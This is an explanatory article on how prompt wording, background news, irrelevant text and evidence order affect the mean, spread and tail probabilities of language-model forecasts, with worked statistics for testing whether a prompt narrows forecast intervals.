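Many forecasting prompts tell the model to avoid overconfidence, act like a superforecaster or start from historical frequencies. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions by comparing 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, all at temperature 0, answered 100 yes/no questions about events up to the end of 2024.

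The average forecast changed little between prompts. It was 45.3% with the plain request and between 42.7% and 47.9% with every other prompt. The standard deviation of the forecasts varied more, from 17.0 to 25.0 percentage points. The prompt that described the model as a superforecaster known for well-calibrated predictions had the same average as the plain request, but a standard deviation of 21.7 points instead of 18.5.

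The published standard deviation describes how much single probabilities differed across questions and models, so a larger one is closer to a sign of confidence than of uncertainty. A model that answered 50% to every question would have a standard deviation of zero, even though 50% is the most uncertain answer. A model that expressed no uncertainty, answering only 0% or 100%, could have a very large one.

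For yes/no forecasts, the mean m and standard deviation s are enough to calculate the average variance that the forecasts express about the events:

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − s²

With the same mean, a larger standard deviation therefore implies less stated uncertainty per event. The average of p(1 − p) is also the forecasts' expected Brier score if their probabilities are correct. We can thus compare the improvement in accuracy expected from a prompt's more confident forecasts with the actual change in accuracy. The fourth column below is calculated from this formula, and the others come from the study.

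| Instruction | Mean forecast | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Average of p(1 − p) | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.3% | 18.5 | 0.214 | n/a |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 45.8% | 18.0 | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Give a prediction interval first | 45.3% | 20.3 | 0.207 | −0.006 |
| You are a well-calibrated superforecaster | 45.3% | 21.7 | 0.201 | −0.001 |
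| Start from the historical base rate | 42.8% | 20.7 | 0.202 | −0.011 |
| Out of 100 similar cases, how many? | 42.7% | 20.2 | 0.204 | −0.014 |
| Reason in Bayesian steps | 47.6% | 25.0 | 0.187 | +0.030 |

The warning about overconfidence had almost no effect. The superforecaster role made the forecasts bolder, which should have improved the Brier score by 0.013, but the score improved by only 0.001. The base-rate prompt made the forecasts about equally bold, and the score improved by 0.011, close to the 0.012 that the extra confidence implied. The added confidence may therefore have been better justified with the base-rate prompt than with the superforecaster role. But the estimates have standard errors of about 0.005, so this difference could be noise.

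The result is much clearer for the Bayesian reasoning prompt, which told the model to start with a prior probability and update it after each piece of information. The forecasts became bold enough that the score should have improved by 0.027, but it worsened by 0.030. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to carry it out properly. Generating five candidate answers and then choosing the best also clearly reduced accuracy.

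Prompting models to use base rates has limited support. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. A simpler analysis that ignored those differences found significant improvements for the two prompts about historical or similar cases and for one that asked the model to identify a general principle first. The researchers then tested 18 longer prompts, many of which combined the more promising instructions, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of these prompts reliably beat the plain request, and one multi-step prompt written by superforecasters made accuracy worse.

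The published standard deviations combine four models, so they don't separate a change in all four from a prompt making one model's forecasts much more extreme and leaving the rest unchanged. They also don't measure how much forecasts vary between runs, because each model answered each question only once per prompt, at temperature 0. They are insensitive to changes near zero, and would hardly change if a prompt lowered ten of the forecasts from 2% to 0.2%.

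They also don't show how the same instructions affect a range for a numerical quantity. One prompt did ask for a prediction interval, but the study analysed only the probability that followed it. A warning about overconfidence might widen a 90% interval for inflation even if it doesn't change a yes/no forecast. Until someone checks this for the model and task in question, such warnings aren't a substitute for stating a confidence level and comparing the intervals with outcomes. The next section covers a different kind of instruction, a warning that the data don't settle the answer.

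### When rewording changes little

Small changes in a prompt's wording often have little effect on a model's stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models factual questions with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured how much the confidence score varied between versions that produced the same answer. The average standard deviation was about 1 percentage point on science questions and 2 points on questions about less familiar facts.

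This is fairly strong evidence of stability, because the measure uses the scores themselves. If one version had raised every score by 20 points, the standard deviation would have been larger. But the instructions differed only trivially, and none assigned a role or urged caution. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the large changes in token probabilities that Kim and Kang found when they replaced a full prompt with a bare question.

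Stable confidence scores can also be uninformative, since a model that always gives 90% as its confidence is perfectly stable. Xia and colleagues found signs of this when they sampled several answers to the same question. Stated confidence hardly changed even when the answers had different meanings and so couldn't all be right. On the less familiar facts, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 61 percentage points. Most of the models they tested were older ones.

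*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports similar stability for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt told the models to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other asked them to give a confidence score on the same scale along with the answer. Across 100 factual questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both correlations were only slightly lower when the models could search the web.

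These correlations show that questions with high confidence under one wording usually had high confidence under the other, but not that the level of confidence stayed the same. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves a correlation unchanged. If confidence on three questions rose from 60%, 75% and 90% to 80%, 87.5% and 95%, the model's stated doubt would have halved on each question, but the correlation would still be 1.

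The same is true of interval widths. Suppose a new wording halves every interval, so that widths of 10, 20 and 40 become 5, 10 and 20. The correlation between the old and new widths is again 1. But if the original 90% intervals were well calibrated and the errors followed a bell curve, coverage would fall to about 59%. Comparing the average widths under the two wordings would reveal the change.

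## Background facts, news and the order of evidence

A good forecaster would give the same answer if a request were reworded, because the facts would be the same. Adding a news article or a table of past figures provides new information, which should change the forecast, but it is harder to say when it should also change the spread and the tails.

### What good updating requires

Suppose a forecaster thinks a building project has an 80% chance of being on track and a 20% chance of being in trouble. If it is on track, the cost follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If it is in trouble, the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is 40. A report on the main contractor is due tomorrow. There is a 20% chance of a bad report, which would raise the chance of trouble to 70%, and an 80% chance of a good one, which would lower it to 7.5%.

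| | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Chance of a cost above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 110 | 28.3 | 800 | 2.1% |
| After a bad report | 135 | 40.9 | 1,675 | 7.4% |
| After a good report | 103.8 | 19.6 | 386 | 0.8% |
| Average after the report | 110 | n/a | 644 | 2.1% |

A bad report should widen the forecast, because it makes the less predictable scenario more likely. Averaged over both possible reports, though, the variance falls from 800 to 644. By the law of total variance, this drop equals the variance of the updated mean across the two reports. An irrelevant report would leave the forecast unchanged.

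The chance of a cost above 200 averages 2.1% after the report, the same as before it. So although relevant evidence should narrow a forecast on average, it shouldn't on average reduce the probability of an outcome beyond a fixed threshold. A model whose tail probabilities shrink whenever it reads something is updating badly.

The same logic applies to any probability or mean. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's news to raise a probability should raise it today, so the direction of the next change should be unpredictable. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five leading models against this standard and also compared the movement in the models' beliefs with the fall in their uncertainty. For a yes/no event, the average squared change in p should equal the average fall in p(1 − p). For example, if a 30% forecast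 has a one-in-three chance of rising to 60% and otherwise falls to 15%, both averages are 0.045. If the average squared change is larger than the average fall in p(1 − p) over many questions, the forecaster is overreacting.

The five models chose simulated experiments in seven biochemical and materials datasets. A separate model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate. All five overreacted to new results, most strongly at the first step. The overreaction remained after Akke and colleagues corrected for measurement noise. Such noise can make even a perfect forecaster appear to overreact, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

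*Martingale Score* (2025) applied a similar test to questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. According to Akke and colleagues, it found the opposite problem, with models drifting back towards their initial view as they reasoned. The two results are compatible because the models in *Martingale Score* reasoned further without receiving new data. Neither study measured the width of a numerical forecast.

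### Predicting a curve from a few points

Lei and Cooper tested whether models' uncertainty follows the evidence, using a task where the uncertainty left by the evidence can be calculated. Models received a few points on an unknown curve and predicted its height at other locations, either in a separate call for each location or all in one reply. In one experiment, GPT-4o received two points from a bell-shaped or S-shaped curve, and the researchers collected 50 completions for each condition.

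To measure the remaining ambiguity, Lei and Cooper generated many curves of the right type from a broad range of parameters and kept only those that passed close to all the observed points. They then calculated the variance of the kept curves' heights at each location. For a bell curve, these heights tend to vary most around the unseen peak. They calculated the rank correlation across locations between this variance and the model's uncertainty, which they measured both at the token level and as the variance of repeated answers.

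As with the correlations in the previous section, a high value means the model was more uncertain in the right places, but not that its spread was the right size. The reference distribution also depends on the range of parameters the researchers started with, and they don't present it as the only correct one.

#### Warnings and hints

With a plain prompt, the correlation was often weak or negative. A warning that many curves could still fit the points improved the correlation when the model answered each location separately. The answers spread out most where the ambiguity was greatest, and the curves kept their general shape. A control warning about colour, texture and smell when discussing food had little effect, so the model was responding to what the warning meant and not just to the presence of a warning.

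This is better evidence than the general advice to avoid overconfidence discussed earlier, because the warning described a specific gap in the data and Lei and Cooper measured the spread directly. A forecaster might similarly tell a model that it has only two quarters of sales figures and that several growth paths fit them, but whether this would improve the width of a sales forecast is untested.

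The warning had much less effect when the model gave all the heights in one reply. The curves were then more coherent but fitted the observed points less well. Separate answers therefore seem better for eliciting uncertainty at one location, but they don't show how the errors in different answers are related, which matters for totals. Suppose a model forecasts sales for each of 12 months, with a standard deviation of 10 units a month. The annual total has a standard deviation of about 35 if the monthly errors are independent, but 120 if every month has the same error. Adding up independent draws can therefore make the forecast for the year far too narrow.

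Naming the correct type of curve in the prompt also improved the predictions, and naming a wrong type made them worse. Additional correct details made larger models such as GPT-4o more confident, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B became less certain when the prompt included a more complex formula. Accurate background information can therefore narrow or widen a forecast, depending on the model.

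GPT-4o's answers were also biased in ways the data didn't justify. Its bell curves rarely rose above a height of about 1, and it often placed the two observed points on opposite sides of the peak, although both could have been on the same side. Repeated answers can therefore vary widely and still leave out a whole group of possible outcomes, such as tall peaks.

#### Adding the points one at a time

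In another experiment, Lei and Cooper revealed 20 points one by one and asked for predictions at 41 locations after each. They used six types of curve and five orders of presentation, with 60 runs per order. Three of the orders used the same points, arranged with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or at random. The other two included a contradictory point, either midway or near the end.

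Confidence, measured from token probabilities, typically fell and then recovered as points accumulated. It reached its lowest level earlier when the most informative points came first. When the least informative points came first, confidence stayed high for longer without the models learning much. A contradictory point caused a sudden drop in accuracy, and accuracy recovered least when that point came late. The same points in a different order could also lead to different final predictions.

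Lei and Cooper note that a new point can only rule curves out, so the set of consistent curves can't grow, and neither can the gap between the highest and lowest of them at any location. They conclude that the drop in confidence comes from how the model revises its beliefs.

That is probably an accurate description, but the drop isn't necessarily a mistake. A forecaster's uncertainty can rise while the range of possible curves shrinks, as it does after the bad report in the building example. A model given two points may reasonably favour a straight line, then become less certain when a third point rules that out. For comparison, the researchers ran a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, on the same points. Its uncertainty shrank steadily, but with the fixed settings they used, that uncertainty depends only on where the points are and not on their heights, so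 a surprising point could not have increased it.

The effect of order is harder to defend, because three orderings of the same points contain the same information and should produce the same final forecast. The Gaussian process produced the same final forecast for all three orderings, but the language models' final forecasts varied with the order.

These differences also affected decisions. On Branin, a standard test function, separate answers from GPT-4o led to better choices of where to sample than the Gaussian process did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers moved the function's best points but kept the initial data similar to the familiar version, and in that case the warning about ambiguity helped.

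The study is a limited guide to forecasting. Most of its data were free of noise, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the effects varied between models. The experiment that added points one at a time measured token confidence, not the spread of repeated answers or the width of a stated interval. A reasoning model that writes out several possible explanations before giving quantiles might behave quite differently.

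### Missing, irrelevant and reordered text

If relevant evidence narrows forecasts on average, removing it should widen them on average. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) tested this by shortening the passages that GPT-4o-mini needed to answer 400 factual questions. The model answered each question ten times at each passage length. Its answers varied more as the passages got shorter, and this variation followed the loss of accuracy fairly closely.

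The share of runs giving the most common answer was a poorer guide. On questions selected because they depended heavily on the passage, accuracy without it was only 5%, but the most common answer appeared in 52% of runs on average. For about 10% of all the questions, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer without the passage. For example, it expanded "AFC" as the name of an Asian football body when the passage was about American football. Repeated sampling can't detect missing information in such cases because the answers don't vary.

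Irrelevant text should not change a forecast. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested two small OpenAI models on problems with three possible states and known correct probabilities. An irrelevant administrative sentence moved 5% to 7% of the token probability between answers on average. Replacing a piece of evidence with contradictory evidence moved 17% to 26%, and after calibration the estimate nearly always moved in the right direction. This part of the study used only 12 scenarios per model, so the size of the distraction effect is uncertain.

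Paraphrases usually made little difference, with the calibrated probabilities staying within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Placing the evidence before the definitions of the three states reduced those figures to 71% and 81%, although the prompt contained the same information. Moving a block of text may therefore matter more than changing a few words.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) shuffled the evidence in 3,059 factual items, each with 3 to 60 pieces of text. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave different probabilities depending on the order, and the differences grew with the number of pieces. Averaging the probabilities over several orders improved Qwen's score by 0.104 log units per token, equivalent to giving the correct text about 11% more probability per token. Llama's gain was only about 1%. On this score, the averaged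 probabilities can't do worse than the typical 
result across the separate orders, so the gain mainly shows how much the order mattered.

In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated their confidence in partial solutions to problems. On average, they were more confident in the same reasoning when additional context surrounded it. If the same happens with forecasts, a long prompt could narrow an interval without providing useful evidence.

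Most of these experiments used small models, and none involved future events. No published study appears to have measured the width of a forecast interval after shuffling news articles or adding irrelevant ones.

### Background and search in numerical forecasts

The closest evidence comes from Qin and Andriushchenko, who tested models on their 1,000 forecasting questions under three conditions: the question alone, the question with background facts, and the question with background facts and a tool for searching news articles. Background facts generally raised the coverage of 90% intervals and improved the interval score, and search improved results further. Weaker open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 gained most, probably because they had more to learn from the articles.

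Coverage could have improved whether the intervals became wider or narrower. News might have moved them closer to the truth, or the models might have widened intervals that were too narrow, which would also tend to improve both measures. Besides supplying news, the search prompt told models to mark each article as relevant or not, to base the forecast only on relevant ones, and to use "wide intervals" if they found none. Some of the benefit could have come from these instructions.

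Models could search any number of times. Across all models, coverage fell steadily from about 86% with one search to about 65% with five, and the interval score got much worse. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that this happened because models searched more on harder questions, rather than because searching made the forecasts worse, since a model that finds a clear answer need not search again.

That explanation is plausible, but the models should still have given wider intervals. A well-calibrated forecaster widens its 90% intervals on questions it recognises as hard, so that they still contain about 90% of outcomes. These models had enough trouble to search five times, but their intervals then missed the truth about two and a half times as often as after one search. Repeated searching is therefore a useful warning sign for users, whether or not it causes the misses. Testing whether it does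 would require assigning the number of searches at random.

Search quality considerably affects forecast accuracy on yes/no questions. In tests of the *AIA Forecaster* system, the Brier score was 0.123 without search and 0.122 with fixed queries to the weaker of two search services. It improved to 0.114 when the model chose its own follow-up queries and used the better service. A crowd forecast in the prompt replaced part of this benefit.

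Tests on past events can overstate the value of search, because search results sometimes reveal what happened after the supposed forecast date. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of its search results leaked information this way. In a test of intervals, such a leak would make a very narrow range look justified when the model had read the answer.

### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared forecasts with and without news on 150 yes/no questions from prediction markets. The prompts with news included up to ten snippets published before the question was created. The table gives the share of correct answers, both averaged over four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and for GPT-5 alone.

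| Topic | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |

News helped with finance and sports but hurt with entertainment and technology. But GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did at least as well with news as without it on every topic. Each topic had only 25 questions, so one changed answer moves a model's score on that topic by four points, and GPT-5 gained only five questions out of 150 overall. The results are consistent with newer models being harder to mislead.

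Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one:

- **Recency.** Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model said no. After reading recent headlines about record highs, it said yes.
- **Rumour.** A model doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading speculation that they would rise that far.
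- **Shifting definitions.** A question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, became a question about the Mid-America Trucking Show, because most of the snippets were about the show.

A careful forecaster would treat each case differently. The headlines about the stock market were relevant but deserved limited weight, since the model already had information on how the index usually behaves. The tariff rumours could justify a somewhat higher probability. The trucking articles were irrelevant to the question and should not have changed the forecast. These examples illustrate possible errors, but the study doesn't measure how often each one occurred.

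The paper's probability scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes/no answers, the score couldn't have been worse than 0.34, even if it had given every correct answer 50% and every wrong one 100%. The prompt asked for a "confidence", which the scoring treated as the probability of yes, so a confident no may sometimes have been scored as a confident yes. The scores therefore don't establish whether news made the models overconfident.

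#### More articles, higher probabilities

Even balanced coverage can shift a forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a study of planted news articles, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 yes/no questions, 15% of which resolved as yes, to test three forecasting systems built on small open models. In the control conditions, the average forecast was 20% when the search found no articles and 46% when it found three to five.

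Questions that attract more coverage may differ from the rest, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that articles raise probabilities. Adding five articles that covered the topic in a balanced way provided stronger evidence. Average forecasts rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, and Brier scores worsened for all three systems. Forecasts also varied between identical runs, but random variation should largely cancel out in an average over 500 questions. The more likely explanation for the rise is that the models treated attention to an event as evidence that it would happen.

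This could seriously distort the probability of a rare event. If a 2% forecast rises by 5 points because the prompt contains several articles about the risk, the estimated risk more than triples. However, the measured shift is an average, so forecasts near zero may not move by that much, and stronger models may resist the effect. Lu and Zhang improved one system's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 by making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median. The system was still a poor forecaster, since always answering 15% would have scored 0.127.

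#### Useful and misleading documents

Some recent benchmarks test how well models forecast complete numerical distributions when given good or bad context. Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, created 279 tasks in which a model must find documents that help predict a series of numbers. Misleading documents covered the wrong variable, organisation or period, contradicted the known history, or were irrelevant. Forecasts improved substantially when the model received the right evidence. When research agents had to find it themselves, most recovered less than 5% of the useful evidence, and over 70% of their citations were to misleading documents. Their forecasts were sometimes worse than those made without documents.

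*Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts made with the correct context, with no context, and with context from another question. Forecasts with the correct context were best, partly because the benchmark kept only cases where the context proved useful.

Both studies score forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which combines the effects of location and width, so the scores alone can't show how irrelevant text affects spread. For example, a bell-curve forecast centred 10 units from the truth scores about 7.25 whether its standard deviation is 5 or 24. If a model's score worsens after it reads irrelevant documents, its forecast may have moved, narrowed too much or widened too much. Publishing the interval widths from these experiments would largely show which of these happened.

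### Counting the same evidence twice

News articles often repeat one another. Suppose a model gives an event a 10% chance and then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. The probability should rise to 25%. If the model reads five such articles based on the same press release and treats them as independent, it will triple the odds five times and reach 96%. Numerical forecasts can become too narrow in the same way. The average of five independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 20, has a standard deviation of about 9, but averaging five copies of one estimate leaves it at 20.

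Murphy addresses this problem in a version of his forecasting system that updates probabilities with Bayes' rule. For each new set of search results, a model rates how typical they would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate call, if it weren't. Both prompts include the earlier evidence, so a repeated story should be rated as typical in both cases and barely change the forecast. The method still relies on the model to detect that two articles share a source.

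*LEAP* assesses each article in isolation, which makes repetition harder to notice. It reports that sparse or weakly relevant evidence usually leads to a wider final distribution, which is the right response to missing information. Plentiful but repetitive coverage can instead make the interval too narrow. Users should therefore remove duplicates and group reports that rely on the same source before supplying articles.

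## Testing whether a prompt changes the spread or tails

Few studies have measured the spread of a forecast under two wordings of a prompt, so anyone who depends on the spread usually has to test their own model and questions. The test takes fairly little work, because two prompts can be compared using repeated answers from the model, without knowing how the forecasted events turned out.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether opening a prompt with "You are an experienced economist" narrows a model's 90% intervals for commodity prices. Iadisernia and Camassa collected only point forecasts from their personas, so their results can't show whether it does.

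### Fix the claim before collecting answers

The analyst should start with a claim that the data could contradict, such as "the role narrows this model's stated 90% interval by at least 20% on average". This example specifies the type of distribution, the measure, the direction and the smallest change that matters.

A claim about tails also needs a threshold, set by the same rule for every question, such as 50% above today's price. Choosing the threshold after seeing the forecasts can reverse the result. For example, a bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 20 gives a 31% chance of exceeding 120, while one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 30 gives 25%. The chances of exceeding 170 are 0.1% for the first curve and 1.0% for the second.

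*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* provides a template for recording such decisions publicly before an experiment. The template covers the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the treatment of refusals, and the number of prompts the researcher tried during development. Trying several prompts is legitimate, but the best-performing one may have done well by luck, so the real test should use new questions.

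### Write prompts that differ in one feature

The analyst needs at least four prompts:

| Prompt | Difference from the base request | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | The starting point |
| Role | Adds "You are an experienced economist" | The effect in question |
| Paraphrase | Says the same thing in other words, with no role | The usual effect of rewording |
| Irrelevant text | Adds a sentence of similar length about the office kitchen | The effect of any extra text |

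The role matters only if its effect is clearly larger than the effects of the paraphrase and the irrelevant sentence. One paraphrase might happen to have no effect, so several are better. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) presents each record of coin tosses in one of four wordings and uses the other three to measure how much wording alone changes the answers.

Some paraphrases should reword the sentence that requests the interval. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence score, the scores were less stable (0.913 on their robustness measure) than when they reworded the request for an answer (0.986).

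A paraphrase must also keep the answer format. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence scores from different templates, one of which asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Scores from that template had a correlation of 0.126 with scores from another, below the study's threshold of 0.60 for stable confidence.

Changing two features of a prompt at once can hide opposite effects. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked models to predict how particular people had answered a survey. Their formal prompt replaced a casual description of each person with a survey record, which changed both the wording and the layout. A follow-up experiment separated the effects of these changes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one question, the formal wording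 moved the predicted distribution 0.137 scale points further from the real one, while the list layout moved it 0.090 closer. The combined prompt moved it about 0.05 further away.

### Repeat, randomise and keep the failures

Running each prompt only once mixes the effect of the wording with ordinary variation between runs. The number of repeats needed depends on the model. In ten runs of Huang and Lee's base prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost perfectly consistent, with reliability scores of at least 0.97 out of 1. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

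Testing a claim about run-to-run spread takes more repeated runs than testing one about stated intervals, because the spread has to be estimated from those runs. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 27% of the standard deviation with eight runs and 13% with 30.

If the model searches the web, different runs may also read different articles. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) collected about 30 forecasts for each of 15 questions, with new searches every time. For 59 basketball games, it instead reused three saved scouting reports on each team. This removed the variation from searching, although the nine forecasts per game still used different pairs of reports. The analyst can similarly give all four prompts the same saved articles. A second test with live search would show whether the role also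 changes what the model looks up.

Asking a model how its forecasts will vary can't replace repeating them. Reber and colleagues asked models to predict the factual points on which their own forecasts would disagree. The predictions overlapped with the actual disagreements less than they would have if the labels had been randomly shuffled.

The analyst should send the prompts for each question close together, in random order and in separate conversations. A model's behaviour can change over weeks even when its name stays the same. When Huang and Lee repeated their base prompt one to two months later, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution on one question had moved 0.085 scale points closer to the real distribution, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had moved 0.044 points further away. In a later check, they alternated five versions of the prompt for each person and finished within about two hours, so any drift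 would have affected all versions equally.

In a probability-updating task, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave substantially different estimates when asked for them in a different order within a conversation. Changing the description of the scenario left the median final probability at 99 for both models, though an answer that close to the limit has little room to rise.

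The analyst should also report refusals, missing bounds and quantiles in the wrong order. Suppose the log width is 1 on 80 familiar questions and 2 on 20 unfamiliar ones, an average of 1.2. If the role prompt changes no interval but makes the model refuse 15 of the unfamiliar questions, the average of the remaining answers drops to 1.06, which looks like a 12% narrowing. Comparing only questions answered under both prompts correctly shows no change in width. The refusals still need reporting, because they remove some of the most uncertain forecasts.

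### Separate a change of shape from a change of centre

For a positive quantity such as a price, log width stays the same when both ends of the interval are multiplied by the same number. If the base interval is 80 to 125, its log width is ln(125/80) = 0.446. If the role prompt gives 90 to 118, the log width is ln(118/90) = 0.271, or 61% of the original. The midpoint on the log scale moves only from 100 to 103. If the original intervals were calibrated and the errors followed a bell curve on the log scale, intervals 61% as wide would cover about 68% of outcomes instead of 90%.

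Ranges for probabilities should be measured in log odds rather than percentage points, because ranges in percentage points shrink near 0 and 1. A range of 40% to 60% spans 0.81 units of log odds. A range of the same width in log odds centred on 5% runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%. The second range spans about 4 percentage points rather than 20 only because its centre is different.

Log odds also suit the stated probability that an outcome falls beyond a tail threshold, but zero has no finite log odds, so the analyst needs to choose a replacement value in advance. A change from 1% to 0% counts as a fall of 2.3 units if the analyst replaces zero with 0.1%, but only 0.7 if the replacement is 0.5%. A result that depends on this choice is weak evidence of the prompt's effect.

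Even log width can miss a change in the tails. Suppose the forecasts have these quantiles:

| Quantile | Base prompt | Role prompt | Base, divided by its median | Role, divided by its median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q5 | 50 | 66 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| q50 | 100 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| q95 | 200 | 242 | 2 | 2.2 |

Total log width falls by only 6%. Dividing each forecast by its median aligns the centres and shows that, on the log scale, the lower side has shrunk by 26% and the upper side has grown by 14%. For quantities that can be negative, the analyst can subtract the median instead.

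The same method can divide a change in tail probability into two parts. If the upper side of each forecast follows a lognormal curve, the chance of exceeding 250 is 1.5% with the base prompt and 4.3% with the role prompt. Moving the base curve's median to 110 without changing its shape would raise the chance to 2.6%, so about 1.1 points of the increase come from the centre and 1.8 from the shape. Changing the shape first attributes about 1.5 points to the centre and 1.3 to the shape. Because the split depends on the order, it is fairest to average the two results, as Huang and Lee do when they split a change in another measure.

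### Compare within questions

Some quantities are much harder to predict than others, so the comparison should take place within each question. For every question, the analyst averages the logarithm of the interval's log width over the repeats of each prompt, then subtracts the base average from the role average:

d = average of ln(W) with the role − average of ln(W) without it

where W is the log width of one interval. An interval that shrinks to 61% of its former log width gives d = ln 0.61 = −0.49. Averaging d over all questions and taking the exponential gives the typical ratio of widths. A change in tail probability works similarly, with log odds in place of ln(W).

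The analyst can measure the uncertainty in this result by resampling the questions. To do this, the analyst draws questions from the original set with replacement, recalculates the average d, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting averages form a confidence interval. All repeats of a question stay together, because eight answers about copper don't provide as much evidence as answers about eight commodities. Closely related questions, such as those on copper and copper mining shares, should also stay together.

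Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose the role's true effect on ln(W) varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, and ln(W) varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 40 questions and eight repeats of each prompt, the correct standard error of the average effect is 0.079. Treating the 320 pairs of answers as independent gives 0.052, which is a third too small.

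The analyst can also run a shuffling test, randomly swapping the two prompts' results within each question and recalculating the average d many times. This works because the prompt labels are arbitrary if the role has no effect. If the role does have an effect, the original average d should be more extreme than most of the shuffled averages.

#### Allow for the number of comparisons

Testing four wordings on three models with two measures requires 24 comparisons. If no wording had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one result would be significant at the 5% level.

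The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by ranking the m p-values from smallest to largest, finding the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepting all results up to that rank. In common situations, this keeps the expected share of false findings among accepted results to 5% or less. The Bonferroni correction is stricter and accepts only results with p-values below 0.05/m. Ten of Huang and Lee's 24 comparisons of individual agreement had 95% intervals that excluded zero, seven survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and five survived Bonferroni.

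Showing that a prompt affects two models differently requires testing the difference between the two effects. A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other isn't enough. Failing to detect narrowing also doesn't prove that the width stayed the same. With 40 questions and a standard error of 0.079, an estimated effect of zero is still compatible with intervals becoming 14% narrower or 17% wider.

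### How many questions to ask

The number of questions needed to detect an average effect is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / effect)²

where SD is the standard deviation of d across questions. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. A 20% narrowing is an effect of ln 0.8 = −0.223. If SD is 0.5, the formula gives about 40 questions. Detecting a 10% narrowing would take about 177.

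Repeats help only up to a point. With the variation assumed above, eight repeats per prompt give an SD of 0.5, so the test needs 40 questions and 640 calls for the two main prompts. One repeat per prompt gives an SD of 0.94, so the test needs about 139 questions but only 278 calls. Adding questions is more efficient than adding repeats if suitable questions are plentiful, but repeats are more useful when the analyst has only a few dozen.

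It is much harder to show that a tail is wrong. Suppose outcomes exceed a model's stated 95th percentile 10% of the time instead of 5%. Detecting this with the same significance level and power takes about 185 resolved questions:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05)² ≈ 185

For outcomes that exceed the 99th percentile 2% of the time instead of 1%, the number is about 980.

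Detecting a change in the tail therefore takes far fewer questions than detecting an error in it. Halving a small tail probability lowers its log odds by about 0.69. If that change varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1, fewer than 20 questions are enough to detect it, and none of them has to resolve. Errors take more questions to detect because an outcome shows only whether a forecast missed, and most forecasts don't miss, while every question shows how far the tail moved.

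### Lessons from 2,430 versions of an experiment

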